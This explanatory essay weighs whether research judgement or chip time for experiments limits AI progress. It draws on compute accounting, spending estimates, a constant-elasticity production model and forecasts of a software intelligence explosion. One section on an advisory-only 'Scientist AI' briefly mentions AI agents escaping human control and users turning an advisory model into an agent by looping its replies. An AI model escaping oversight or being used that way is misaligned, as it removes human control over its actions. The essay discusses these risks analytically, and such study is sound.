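# Research taste or experiment compute: which limits AI progress, and what a purely advisory model could add

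## How ideas and chips combine in AI research

Progress in artificial intelligence comes largely from experiments. Developers propose a change to the way they build a model, try it out on specialised computer chips, and keep it if the results improve. This work requires both judgement about what to try, which researchers call research taste, and chip time to try it. People who study the pace of AI progress disagree about which is scarcer. The answer affects forecasts of how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research, and of what a very capable AI could contribute if it only gave advice.

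A team preparing a new language model, an AI that reads and writes text, might have enough chips to properly test ten changes to its training recipe over three months, while its members have proposed fifty. The recipe is the choice of data, the design of the network and the settings of the training procedure. If twenty of the fifty changes would help, a team that picks its ten tests at random will find four useful changes on average, and a team with flawless judgement will find ten. A team with five times the chips can find all twenty without having to choose which changes to test.

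The numbers are invented, but real teams describe the same problem. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open AI models, built SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The team warns that nobody has enough time or compute (chip time) to test every idea. In its experience, a careful test of an irrelevant choice wastes as much compute as a sloppy test of an important one.

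### One change, from hypothesis to finished model

Suppose one item on the list is a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of training text. The team's recipe uses AdamW, a standard choice, but one member suspects that a newer optimiser called Muon would get more learning out of the same compute. Proposing Muon and giving it one of the ten places both take judgement. As a crude filter, Hugging Face suggests skipping any change that neither helps the model's intended use nor improves training. All of this takes almost no chip time.

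Someone then designs the test, usually an ablation, which here means training two small models that differ only in the optimiser. Choosing their size also takes judgement, because a small model needs less compute but its results may mislead. The compute needed rises steeply with size. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mix of training data, lists the GPU-hours its runs took (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). A model with 30 million parameters took 0.2 GPU-hours, one with 100 million took 1.7, one with 1 billion took 233, and one with 4 billion took about 1,700. The compute for one run of the largest model would cover about 8,500 runs of the smallest. Part of this gap arises because the small models were trained on far less text, which is another way they differ from the model the team wants.

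An engineer then writes the code and runs the experiment on the chips. Suppose the Muon model finishes with the lower loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. That could be luck, since two runs of the same recipe rarely end with exactly the same loss. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had human experts and AI models direct machine-learning experiments under the same chip budget. In the transcripts they reviewed, the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later rejected any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Repeating a run uses chip time, but a team that skips it can end up with a change in the final model that only seemed to help by chance.

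A good small result justifies a larger run, but it may not hold at that scale. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of the Hugging Face account, reports that two newer optimizers, Muon and AdEMAMix, reached lower loss than AdamW in the SmolLM3 team's small tests. At the full 3 billion parameters, they tended to diverge, meaning that training became unstable, and the team stayed with AdamW. The team had to decide whether the larger test was worth the compute. Without it, they would have discovered the problem in the final run, where it would have wasted the most compute.

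When a change passes its test, the team adds it to the baseline, the current best recipe, and tests the next change against the new baseline. Changes interact, so the order of testing can affect which ones the team keeps. After these tests comes the final training run, which can also go wrong. While training SmolLM3 on eleven trillion tokens (pieces of words), Hugging Face's team restarted the run after one trillion.

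Even a clever team could not reason its way past most of this, according to Hugging Face, because intuition about language models often fails. For example, training on a huge archive of scientific papers does not produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, although the papers would seem to be superb training text. The cause is apparently their narrow academic style. That is easy to explain once the result is known, and whether a much better reasoner would have predicted it is close to the central question in the dispute.

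### Where the chip time goes, and which skills direct it

AI developers use chips for different jobs, and a chip can do only one of them at a time. Experiment compute is chip time used for trial runs and tests. Training compute is chip time used for the final run that produces the released model. Inference compute is chip time used to run a finished model, either for customers or for the developer's own researchers.

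Few developers publish how their computing time divides between final training runs and development, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, does. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the chip time behind its Olmo 3 family of language models, whose largest members have 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, and development took 6.85 million, or 82 percent of the total. Development's share was 68.5 percent for pretraining, the long first stage on general text, and 97.5 percent for mid-training, where the team experimented heavily with recipes for mixing data. Reinforcement learning, a late stage that rewards a model for correct answers, also required many trials. One reason, according to the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), is that theory there is less developed, so the team has to find good settings by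 running several experiments for each base model. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, drawn from financial disclosures, that final runs make up only 10 to 23 percent of research compute spending at three major AI companies.

These figures show that experiments use most of the chips, but not that experiments are short of chips. The 6.85 million hours include failed runs and searches over settings, and a team with poor judgement would also have used many hours. The categories also overlap somewhat. During reinforcement learning the model writes long answers for grading, which Morrison and colleagues note is functionally the same as inference, though they count it as training or development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no public data on the inference compute that companies use for their own research.

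The human work also has two parts. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, describes them using two job titles common at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, monitor runs, find bugs and build datasets. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI systems appeared to help most with the engineers' part, implementation. The scientists' part is roughly what Jaffe and Sherburn mean by research taste: skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

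Research taste has two parts, and a researcher can have one without the other. Problem choice means judging which question is worth working on. Experimental taste means judging which experiments to run on a chosen problem and what their results mean. Picking ten of the fifty changes takes experimental taste, because the team has already settled on improving this recipe for this model. Whether anyone needed the model was a matter of problem choice. Hugging Face's staff blame poor problem choice for many failed training projects, in which the code was sound and the settings were sensible but nobody wanted the result.

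Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste in chip time. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach some score and another researcher needs 20, the second researcher has a compute multiplier of two. They caution that, because their experiments run one after another on a single chip, a multiplier of two means the same result in half the time on the same hardware, not the same result in the same time on half the hardware. A longer sequence of runs gives a researcher more chances to learn from each result before planning the next, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments per round.

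### What it means for an input to be the constraint

The binding constraint on research is the input that would speed up progress most if it were increased now. This depends on the effect of adding a little more of the input, not on the input's overall importance. A bakery with plenty of flour and one small oven needs flour to bake, but another sack would not let it bake more bread. In AI research, nobody can directly compare one more chip with one more unit of good judgement. Economists avoid this problem by comparing percentage changes. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage by which the output rises when that input rises by one percent and everything else stays the same.

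The team's output is the number of useful changes it finds. A team picking at random runs ten tests, of which 40 percent succeed, and finds four. With 10 percent more chips, it runs eleven tests and finds 4.4 on average, also 10 percent more, so the elasticity is one. Raising its success rate by a tenth instead, from 40 to 44 percent, has the same effect, so both inputs matter equally here. Once every pick succeeds, picking can't improve and only more tests will help. A team with enough chips to run all fifty tests gains nothing from more chips or better picking, and needs better proposals instead.

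The answer therefore changes when one input grows faster than another. Suppose the team's chips grow fourfold while the list stays at fifty changes. Forty tests chosen at random find sixteen useful changes and forty chosen perfectly find all twenty, so perfect judgement now multiplies the yield by only 1.25, down from 2.5. But if the list also grows to five hundred changes of the same average quality, perhaps because AI systems generate proposals, perfect choices find forty useful changes against sixteen, and the multiplier returns to 2.5. In practice, Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Headcount is a poor measure of taste, so these rates alone do not show whether taste or compute is becoming the tighter limit.

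How much this matters depends on how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If the team loses half its chips and can run only five tests, it can still find four useful changes by doubling its success rate to 80 percent. That even trade is the borderline case, where σ equals 1. With chips for only three tests, the team cannot find four useful changes, however good its judgement. Economic models of AI research that treat compute as a complement include a limit of this kind.

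Cunningham and colleagues consider that either human labour or experiment compute could hold research back. Human labour could be the limit if AI systems can do only some of it, for example because they lack taste. Experiment compute could be the limit if chips and AI capability turn out to be strong complements. Toner and colleagues describe the general pattern with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up nearly all the time. Even if an AI writes code instantly, the team still has to wait for its experiments to run and debate what the results mean.

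### A model that only advises

Here, an advisory model is an AI that answers only in words. People decide what to run. The model does not operate machines or add to the team's chips.

The idea of a purely advisory model comes from worries about safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals, could escape human control as they grow more capable. Instead, they propose a "Scientist AI" whose only actions would be its answers to questions. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to give answers as probabilities. They expect it to help human scientists speed up research, check what other AI systems propose to do, and help people build still smarter AI more safely.

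Its research cycle resembles the stages above. The Scientist AI would hold many competing theories at once and propose experiments likely to tell them apart. Humans would perform or simulate the experiments and feed back the results. The measure of a good experiment is how much uncertainty it should remove, which is close to a mathematical definition of experimental taste, although a team short of chips would also want to divide by the cost of the run. Jaffe and Sherburn's test has a similar division of labour. The AI they assess may only describe experiments, and a separate AI, the same one every time, writes the code and runs them. (The best model they tested now beats their human experts on this measure.)

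Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an advisory system's answers change the world through the people who act on them. They also warn that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out each reply automatically and feeding back what happened. Whether a model is advisory therefore depends on how it is used as well as how it is built, and it remains advisory only while people actually decide whether to run the experiments it suggests.

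For the team with fifty proposals, a flawless adviser raises the number of useful changes from four to ten if the members were picking at random, and from eight to ten if they were already right eight times out of ten. The team still gets only ten tests either way. The example may well understate the adviser's value, since it treats all useful changes as equally valuable and the list as fixed. A good adviser might add a fifty-first proposal worth more than all the others combined. How far a developer could rely on advice instead of agents without falling behind depends on which of these cases is closer to reality, and so does how much a supposedly safe adviser would itself speed up AI development.

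Advice also uses chips. Jaffe and Sherburn let their AI researchers think as long as they liked within a time limit and did not count that thinking against the chip budget. In a company with a fixed stock of chips, the adviser's reasoning takes chip time away from experiments.

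## The case that compute for experiments is the scarce input

People who think compute for experiments is scarce can point to OpenAI's spending. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Roughly 10 percent of that paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to trial runs, basic research, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

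The estimate has weak points. Its total comes from documents that investors received in September 2024, which used projections for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion. It also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Still, only a very large error would overturn the conclusion that final runs took a small share of the spending. If research had cost $1 billion instead of $2 billion, final runs would account for about 12 percent.

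Smaller companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings to estimate that final runs made up 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Both are Chinese developers whose budgets were a small fraction of OpenAI's. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

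Experiments may also be taking a growing share of compute. Development's 82 percent share at the Allen Institute was up from about half in an earlier accounting by Morrison and colleagues. They attribute the rise to extra training stages, since a project with only pretraining has one major cycle of trials and Olmo 3 had at least six. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the earlier Tülu 3 open models, writes in a Manning textbook that finding a recipe for the stages after pretraining can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final few runs.

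Denain and Wu count dollars spent rather than calculations performed, so their figures include the time chips sit idle while people fix bugs or prepare the next run. Even in Olmo 3's heavily optimised reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time while it finished writing answers. Better engineering could therefore relieve part of the shortage.

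### Why spending is evidence, and where the inference fails

Suppose a company spends $60 million on experiment compute and $40 million on researchers. If it minimizes the cost of its research, the last dollar spent on each must add the same amount of research. Otherwise, it could get more research by moving a dollar from one to the other. One percent more compute costs $600,000 and one percent more researchers costs $400,000, so the extra compute must add one and a half times as much research. If one percent more of both gives one percent more research, compute contributes 0.6 of that and researchers 0.4. These are the elasticities, and they equal the shares of spending. Cunningham and colleagues derive the result for any number of inputs.

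They also warn that it needs each input's share of all research spending, which the figures above do not give. Epoch AI's 90 percent compares experiments with final runs. Both use chips, so comparing chips with people also requires payroll figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds had all gone on experiments, 10 percent more compute would add nearly 7 percent to research effort, and 10 percent more researchers would add just over 3 percent. The true figure for compute must be lower, because the two thirds also includes final runs.

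Companies can also misjudge what helps them. In that case, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, their spending shows what they believe about their inputs, which is still evidence, but weaker. More seriously for the question of taste, the argument assumes that a company can buy more of any input at a going price. It can get more chips this way, but not more good judgement. Its payroll mostly reflects how many researchers it has and what rivals would pay them, so a company with a small payroll could still be severely short of taste.

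Finally, the shares apply only to small changes from today's mix. What would happen if AI suddenly supplied a thousand times as much research labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Changes in the shares over time could help estimate σ. If compute and labour are complements, compute's share of spending should fall as chips get cheaper relative to wages, because a company can't do much with cheap chips unless it also hires people. A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a note discussed below, observed that no such fall seems to have happened. Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate σ from changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

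### What people in the field report

Lambert makes this case from experience in *State of play of AI progress*, from his newsletter Interconnects. He responds to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI researchers eventually make progress 100 times faster or more. Lambert thinks this very unlikely, arguing that past progress has followed increases in compute too closely for AI research to become self-reinforcing. He also doubts that any leading company would give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of chips, since all of them are short of compute and use most of it for fairly predictable gains in the next model.

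But Lambert does not think compute is the only limit. He describes much of the work as looking through data, building intuitions and gambling on large runs. The Tülu 3 team found that a small artificial dataset meant to teach instruction-following also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find. This part of his argument supports the view that taste is scarce at least as much as the view that compute is.

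A commenter defending *AI 2027* replied that the forecast already allows for these difficulties. In the forecast, automating all the engineering would make progress only about five times faster. AIs as good as the best human researchers would make it about 25 times faster, though the company could use a fifth of its compute to run 200,000 copies of them at 40 times human speed, the equivalent of eight million workers. That is a small gain for so much labor, which implies that the forecast already assumes compute limits progress substantially.

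Interviews give similarly mixed evidence. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. Three said that compute could hold back automation even once AI systems were able to do the work, because companies might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, although these seemed to take little dedicated time compared with coding and debugging. That difference in time is weak evidence about whether better ideas would help more than more chips, because an input that takes few hours can still be scarce.

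OpenAI has since moved in the direction that those three researchers doubted. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute spent running its own models as programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent now, but nobody outside the company knows the current figure. OpenAI evidently thought that using that compute for coding would help research more than running further experiments. This counts against the view that experiment compute is the only scarce input, but it doesn't show that taste is scarce, because coding is a different skill.

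Total chip purchases are harder to interpret because they also cover serving customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that includes compute for customers. Customer demand is also why Anthropic has been looking for more compute. Secrecy may add to the shortage. Ai2 (the Allen Institute) says that closed developers use substantial compute on experiments whose results never leave the company. If rivals repeat those experiments, publishing the results would reduce the total compute needed.

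### The ceiling on what extra labour can do

The formal argument is about the future, when AI might supply far more research labour than people do now. It uses an equation that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

R = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is the pace of research, E is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the starting point. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

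Choose units in which E, L and R all equal 1 today. Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow:

R = [a + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows. At ρ = −0.5, multiplying labour by 100 cuts L^ρ to 1/10 of its original value, and multiplying it by 10,000 cuts it to 1/100. The labour term approaches zero, and the bracket falls towards a. Because the outer exponent, 1/ρ, is also negative, R rises as the bracket shrinks. But the bracket never falls below a, so R never rises above a^(1/ρ), however much labour the company adds.

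With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the exponent is −5, so the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32. The ceiling is 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 2 at ρ = −1. The table also shows how fast research would go with ten times and a thousand times today's labour.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
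| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The rows differ enormously at the ceiling but little with ten times the labour, so it would be hard to tell them apart by measuring modest changes in staffing. As labour grows, the elasticity of R with respect to compute rises from a towards 1, so compute becomes the binding constraint even if it was not at the start.

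The ceiling also depends on the weight a. At ρ = −0.2, raising a from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 7.6. A high share of spending on experiments therefore strengthens the formal argument, but only if that share measures a.

Tom Davidson examines the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI improving AI algorithms at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. He sets *a* at 0.5 because companies evidently want more of both inputs, since they pay high salaries and their researchers ask for more compute. His chart rounds the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 30.

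Davidson was responding partly to a post by Epoch AI. The post borrowed a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing because there was no good estimate for AI research. That σ corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to about 100. Someone who accepts these numbers can also argue that research will slow down after it reaches its top speed if the stock of chips is fixed, because ideas get harder to find and each new improvement will need more experiments.

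### Davidson's objections and the replies to them

Davidson thinks the borrowed estimates deserve little weight because they are messy and come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten. He adds that economists use this equation for its convenient mathematical properties, and that nobody has tested it over such a range. These objections are fair, but they don't favour a higher ρ over a lower one, and they leave both sides without a good estimate.

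Estimates over longer periods do tend to give a higher ρ, near zero. Davidson cites the economist Charles Jones's explanation that firms given more workers eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. In the extreme, enough of them could work through a neural network's arithmetic by thought alone, without running the experiment. Davidson grants that this is not feasible in practice. AI thinking also runs on chips, so it would use far more compute than it saved. Even with less extreme changes, researchers would need experiments to find out whether the new methods work.

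Davidson puts more weight on intelligence. Studies of manufacturing measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was that progress would be six times faster. This rests on only eight guesses, but if they are right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4 with a = 0.5, because those values cap the speed-up at 5.7 times even with unlimited labour. In the forum discussion, Davidson also describes a limit that better staff might not remove. If experiments must run in sequence and each takes a minimum time, the number that fit into a day could cap progress however many chips are available. He thinks this effect is real but doubts it is strong, since no other science has reached a point where more research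 effort was useless.

Another objection is that the equation should count experiments instead of compute, since compute is only the means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both research labor and the number of experiments would therefore grow during a software intelligence explosion, but the argument for a ceiling assumes that one of them stays fixed.

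The natural reply is that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs are informative enough, and greater efficiency does not increase their number. Davidson defines such an experiment as one that uses 1 percent of the compute of a frontier training run. By Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI, 1 percent of the combined cost of the final training runs of 2024 is about $4.8 million, so the remaining $4.5 billion of the budget would pay for roughly 940 experiments of that size. If spending on final runs grows as fast as the total budget, the number stays the same.

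Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller runs. He also points out that over ten years the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. A commenter objected that the number may not have fallen for a single company. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still devote half its training compute to 500 runs, each a thousandth of full size. Davidson's impression is that the largest runs also outgrew companies' own compute, but he is not confident.

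Experimental taste enters the equation in much the same way as efficient algorithms. If better choices make each chip-hour of experiments as useful as two, 2E replaces E and the ceiling doubles, from 32 to 64 at ρ = −0.2. Better choices therefore raise the ceiling, while more labour of ordinary skill can only bring research closer to it. The gain is limited by how much better the available experiments are than those already being chosen. In the example of ten tests and fifty proposals, perfect choices are at most 2.5 times as valuable as random ones.

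Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. After talking to AI researchers about ways to use less compute, he can't believe that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he is doubtful about anything below thirtyfold. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and he accepts that a sceptic could hold that the maximum is that low. His last argument is that developers need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on compute-heavy experiments, perhaps better software around existing models or models that generate their own training data. But developers would still have to test whether any of these improvements worked.

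Commenters raised the strongest challenge to the equation. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, and human labour by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become a hard limit long ago, and adding researchers now should speed up progress enormously. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the equation. The objection is weaker if E counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less than the amount of compute. So the argument for a ceiling depends heavily on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

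Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Compute would then be unlikely to stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that algorithmic efficiency could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He says that the exact value of ρ within his range matters little while AI multiplies research labour by up to a thousand. This seems to understate the difference somewhat, since in the table a thousand times the labour makes research 32 times faster at ρ = 0 and 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2. Even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one.

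## The case that research taste is the scarce input

The ceiling on research limits what extra labour of ordinary skill can achieve, but people who think taste is scarce are concerned with exceptional skill. Their core claim is that taste multiplies what a lab gets from its compute. A researcher whose experiments produce useful results twice as often gets as much from one cluster as a rival gets from two. The rival can eventually buy a second cluster, but no lab can get another researcher that skilled on demand.

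Evidence that companies are short of chips is also evidence that good judgement about experiments is worth a lot to them. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little, because they arrive at the same two insights. Similarly, perfect judgement helped the team with fifty proposals most when it had chips for only a few tests.

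Some people doubt that the compute shortage is severe. A reader of the AI Futures Model, a forecast discussed below, pointed out that Anthropic serves millions of customers while it trains new models, and asked whether it couldn't double its research compute within the year if it wanted to. That would be expensive, because the chips would have to come from paying customers or new data centres, but the company has no comparable way to double its research taste.

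### Taste builds up and fades

Oliver Sourbut, who has written online about the automation of AI research, treats compute and taste as almost direct multipliers of new insight. Twice the compute means twice as many experiments. Twice the taste means proposing and running useful experiments twice as often. (He discounts experiments that run side by side, since none of them can benefit from what the others find.)

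In his account, taste consists of rules of thumb for coming up with experiments, improving them and choosing among them. Researchers acquire it from their own experiments and from other people's, which they can learn about through textbooks and conversations with experts. Taste also declines, because people forget and because, in a fast-moving field, rules learned on older models fit newer ones less well. In one small example, what the SmolLM3 team learned about Muon from smaller models did not hold at 3 billion parameters.

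This makes taste hard to increase. To improve its taste without running more experiments, a top team has to learn more from each one, which takes very sharp people and an organisation in which they learn from one another. Adding staff does not achieve this. Sourbut thinks doubling a team's taste is very difficult.

He also doubts that thinking harder about each experiment can make up for much. Suppose a researcher writes down many independent proposals, can always recognise the best one, and runs only that. If the proposals' quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in thinking helps less than the one before. Sourbut grants that real researchers build on their earlier proposals, which may sometimes work better than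 starting afresh.

### The equation in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the multiplier into a forecast of when AI will automate its own development. The project also produced *AI 2027*. It expects that improvements in taste would be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion. The central equation is short:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

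Experiment throughput combines coding labour and experiment compute through the constant-elasticity formula from the previous section, with a median ρ of −0.155. To allow for diminishing returns, the builders first raise compute to the power of 0.65 and take roughly the square root of coding labour. They then multiply the resulting throughput by research taste. Compute still limits what coders can do. The builders' 90 percent range for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times, so the ceiling is very uncertain.

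The AI Futures Model puts taste outside the formula, so doubling taste raises research effort by 100 percent. In the previous section, better choices made each chip-hour count double, so 2E replaced E. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, this raises the pace of research by only 40 percent at today's level of labour. Which treatment is right depends on what good judgement saves. Finding a way to test an idea on a smaller model saves mainly chip time, which fits the previous section's treatment. The AI Futures Model is a better fit when a researcher replaces a useless experiment with a useful one, because that makes better use of the coders' time as well as the chips.

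Diminishing returns to compute make taste more valuable still. Even if compute were the only limit on throughput, doubling it would multiply throughput by only 2^0.65, or about 1.6. In this model, matching the effect of doubling taste would therefore take about 2.9 times as much compute. This result depends on the assumption that compute has diminishing returns and taste does not.

The builders assume that taste is lognormally distributed among researchers. This means its logarithm follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. They set the median researcher at 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, so that factor is about 1.5.

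AI goes on the same scale. As AI improves, it climbs the bell curve and takes over from every researcher whose taste is worse. The company's taste is the average of what remains. At first this changes little. When AI reaches the human median and replaces the lower half of the staff, the average rises by only 12 percent. By the 84th percentile it has risen by 46 percent, and by the 99.9th it is 3.4 times its starting value. After that, everyone relies on the AI's taste, which can keep improving. (Whether better taste alone could keep speeding up progress, which the builders call a taste-only singularity, also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.)

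Averaging is probably the model's weakest step. In a company with 1,000 researchers, replacing the best one with a median one would lower the average by only a quarter of a percent. A reader objected that top researchers surely contribute more than this because they can set research directions. One of the builders replied that they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A more realistic version would need to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls. The model also ignores that people and AIs with different strengths might make better choices together.

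If a few people set the direction for everyone else, their taste is even scarcer than the model implies. But the company already benefits from their taste, so an AI that only matched it would add less. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland judged that real companies already get about half of the benefit, on a logarithmic scale, of moving from an all-median staff to an all-best one. Applied to the 3.7-fold figure, this would leave a 1.9-fold gain from AI that matched the best people, compared with 3.4-fold under averaging.

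### The evidence for a 3.7-fold advantage

The 3.7 is a judgement, and the surveys behind such estimates are very small. Davidson cites one in which Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, between November 2024 and March 2025. The median estimate of the speed-up from having only the best researchers, instead of only median ones, was 6.25-fold, including a factor of 3.25 from experiment selection. Kokotajlo and Lifland define experiment selection as thinking of experiments, ranking them and interpreting their results, which is close to research taste. Before they saw the answers, they had guessed a total speed-up of 4-fold.

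A later survey with twelve responses suggests that a standard deviation in research taste is worth about as much near the top of the range as nearer the middle, as the lognormal assumption requires. The model's builders give the survey little weight.

Lifland later raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4 in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) because of a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo was already using 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead uses 4.35. The three work together and draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement adds little support for these figures.

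Kokotajlo and Lifland also collected guesses about how much ten times as much compute would speed up a researcher's own work. The median answer was a factor between 1.2 and 2 in a Twitter poll with 185 responses, and 1.18 among six AI safety researchers. Compared with the factor of 3.25 for taste, these answers suggest that researchers would gain more from better ideas than from more chips. However, the respondents probably needed less compute than researchers at the leading companies do. For those companies, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that losing 90 percent of the compute would slow progress to 40 percent of its current pace.

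People who think taste is the scarce input also cite salaries. According to Epoch AI, superstar researchers earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues at leading companies. This shows that companies compete hard for these researchers, but it is poor evidence of how much better their taste is. Small differences in ability can lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people cannot replace them, as with sprinters and pop singers. A researcher who is twice as good as the median could therefore earn far more than twice as much. Part of the pay may also be for managing teams, or for knowing the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run.

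Some forecasts of rapid progress do not rely on exceptional taste. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Most of the model's simulations end with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Its author suspects that existing trends in compute and automation would produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman taste. This weakens the claim that taste is indispensable, though the forecast assumes that compute keeps growing.

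### How better judgement saves chip time

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives a more concrete picture of what better judgement might save. In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

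The researchers guessed that AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster overall. Most said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. But the copies would have the same skills as the people they replaced, so the question was about the value of more thinking and labour, and only indirectly about better taste.

Researchers can save compute by running smaller tests. An AI that had studied many earlier results might better predict which ideas need a large run and which can be tested on a small model. Small runs are already standard practice, and the time needed to write their code usually limits how many a team can do. Some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones, which limits the saving.

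AI copies could also watch every run and stop it once its result is clear. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching, so a run that has clearly succeeded or failed by midnight keeps using its chips until morning. Deciding that a result is clear takes judgement, because a promising change can start slowly.

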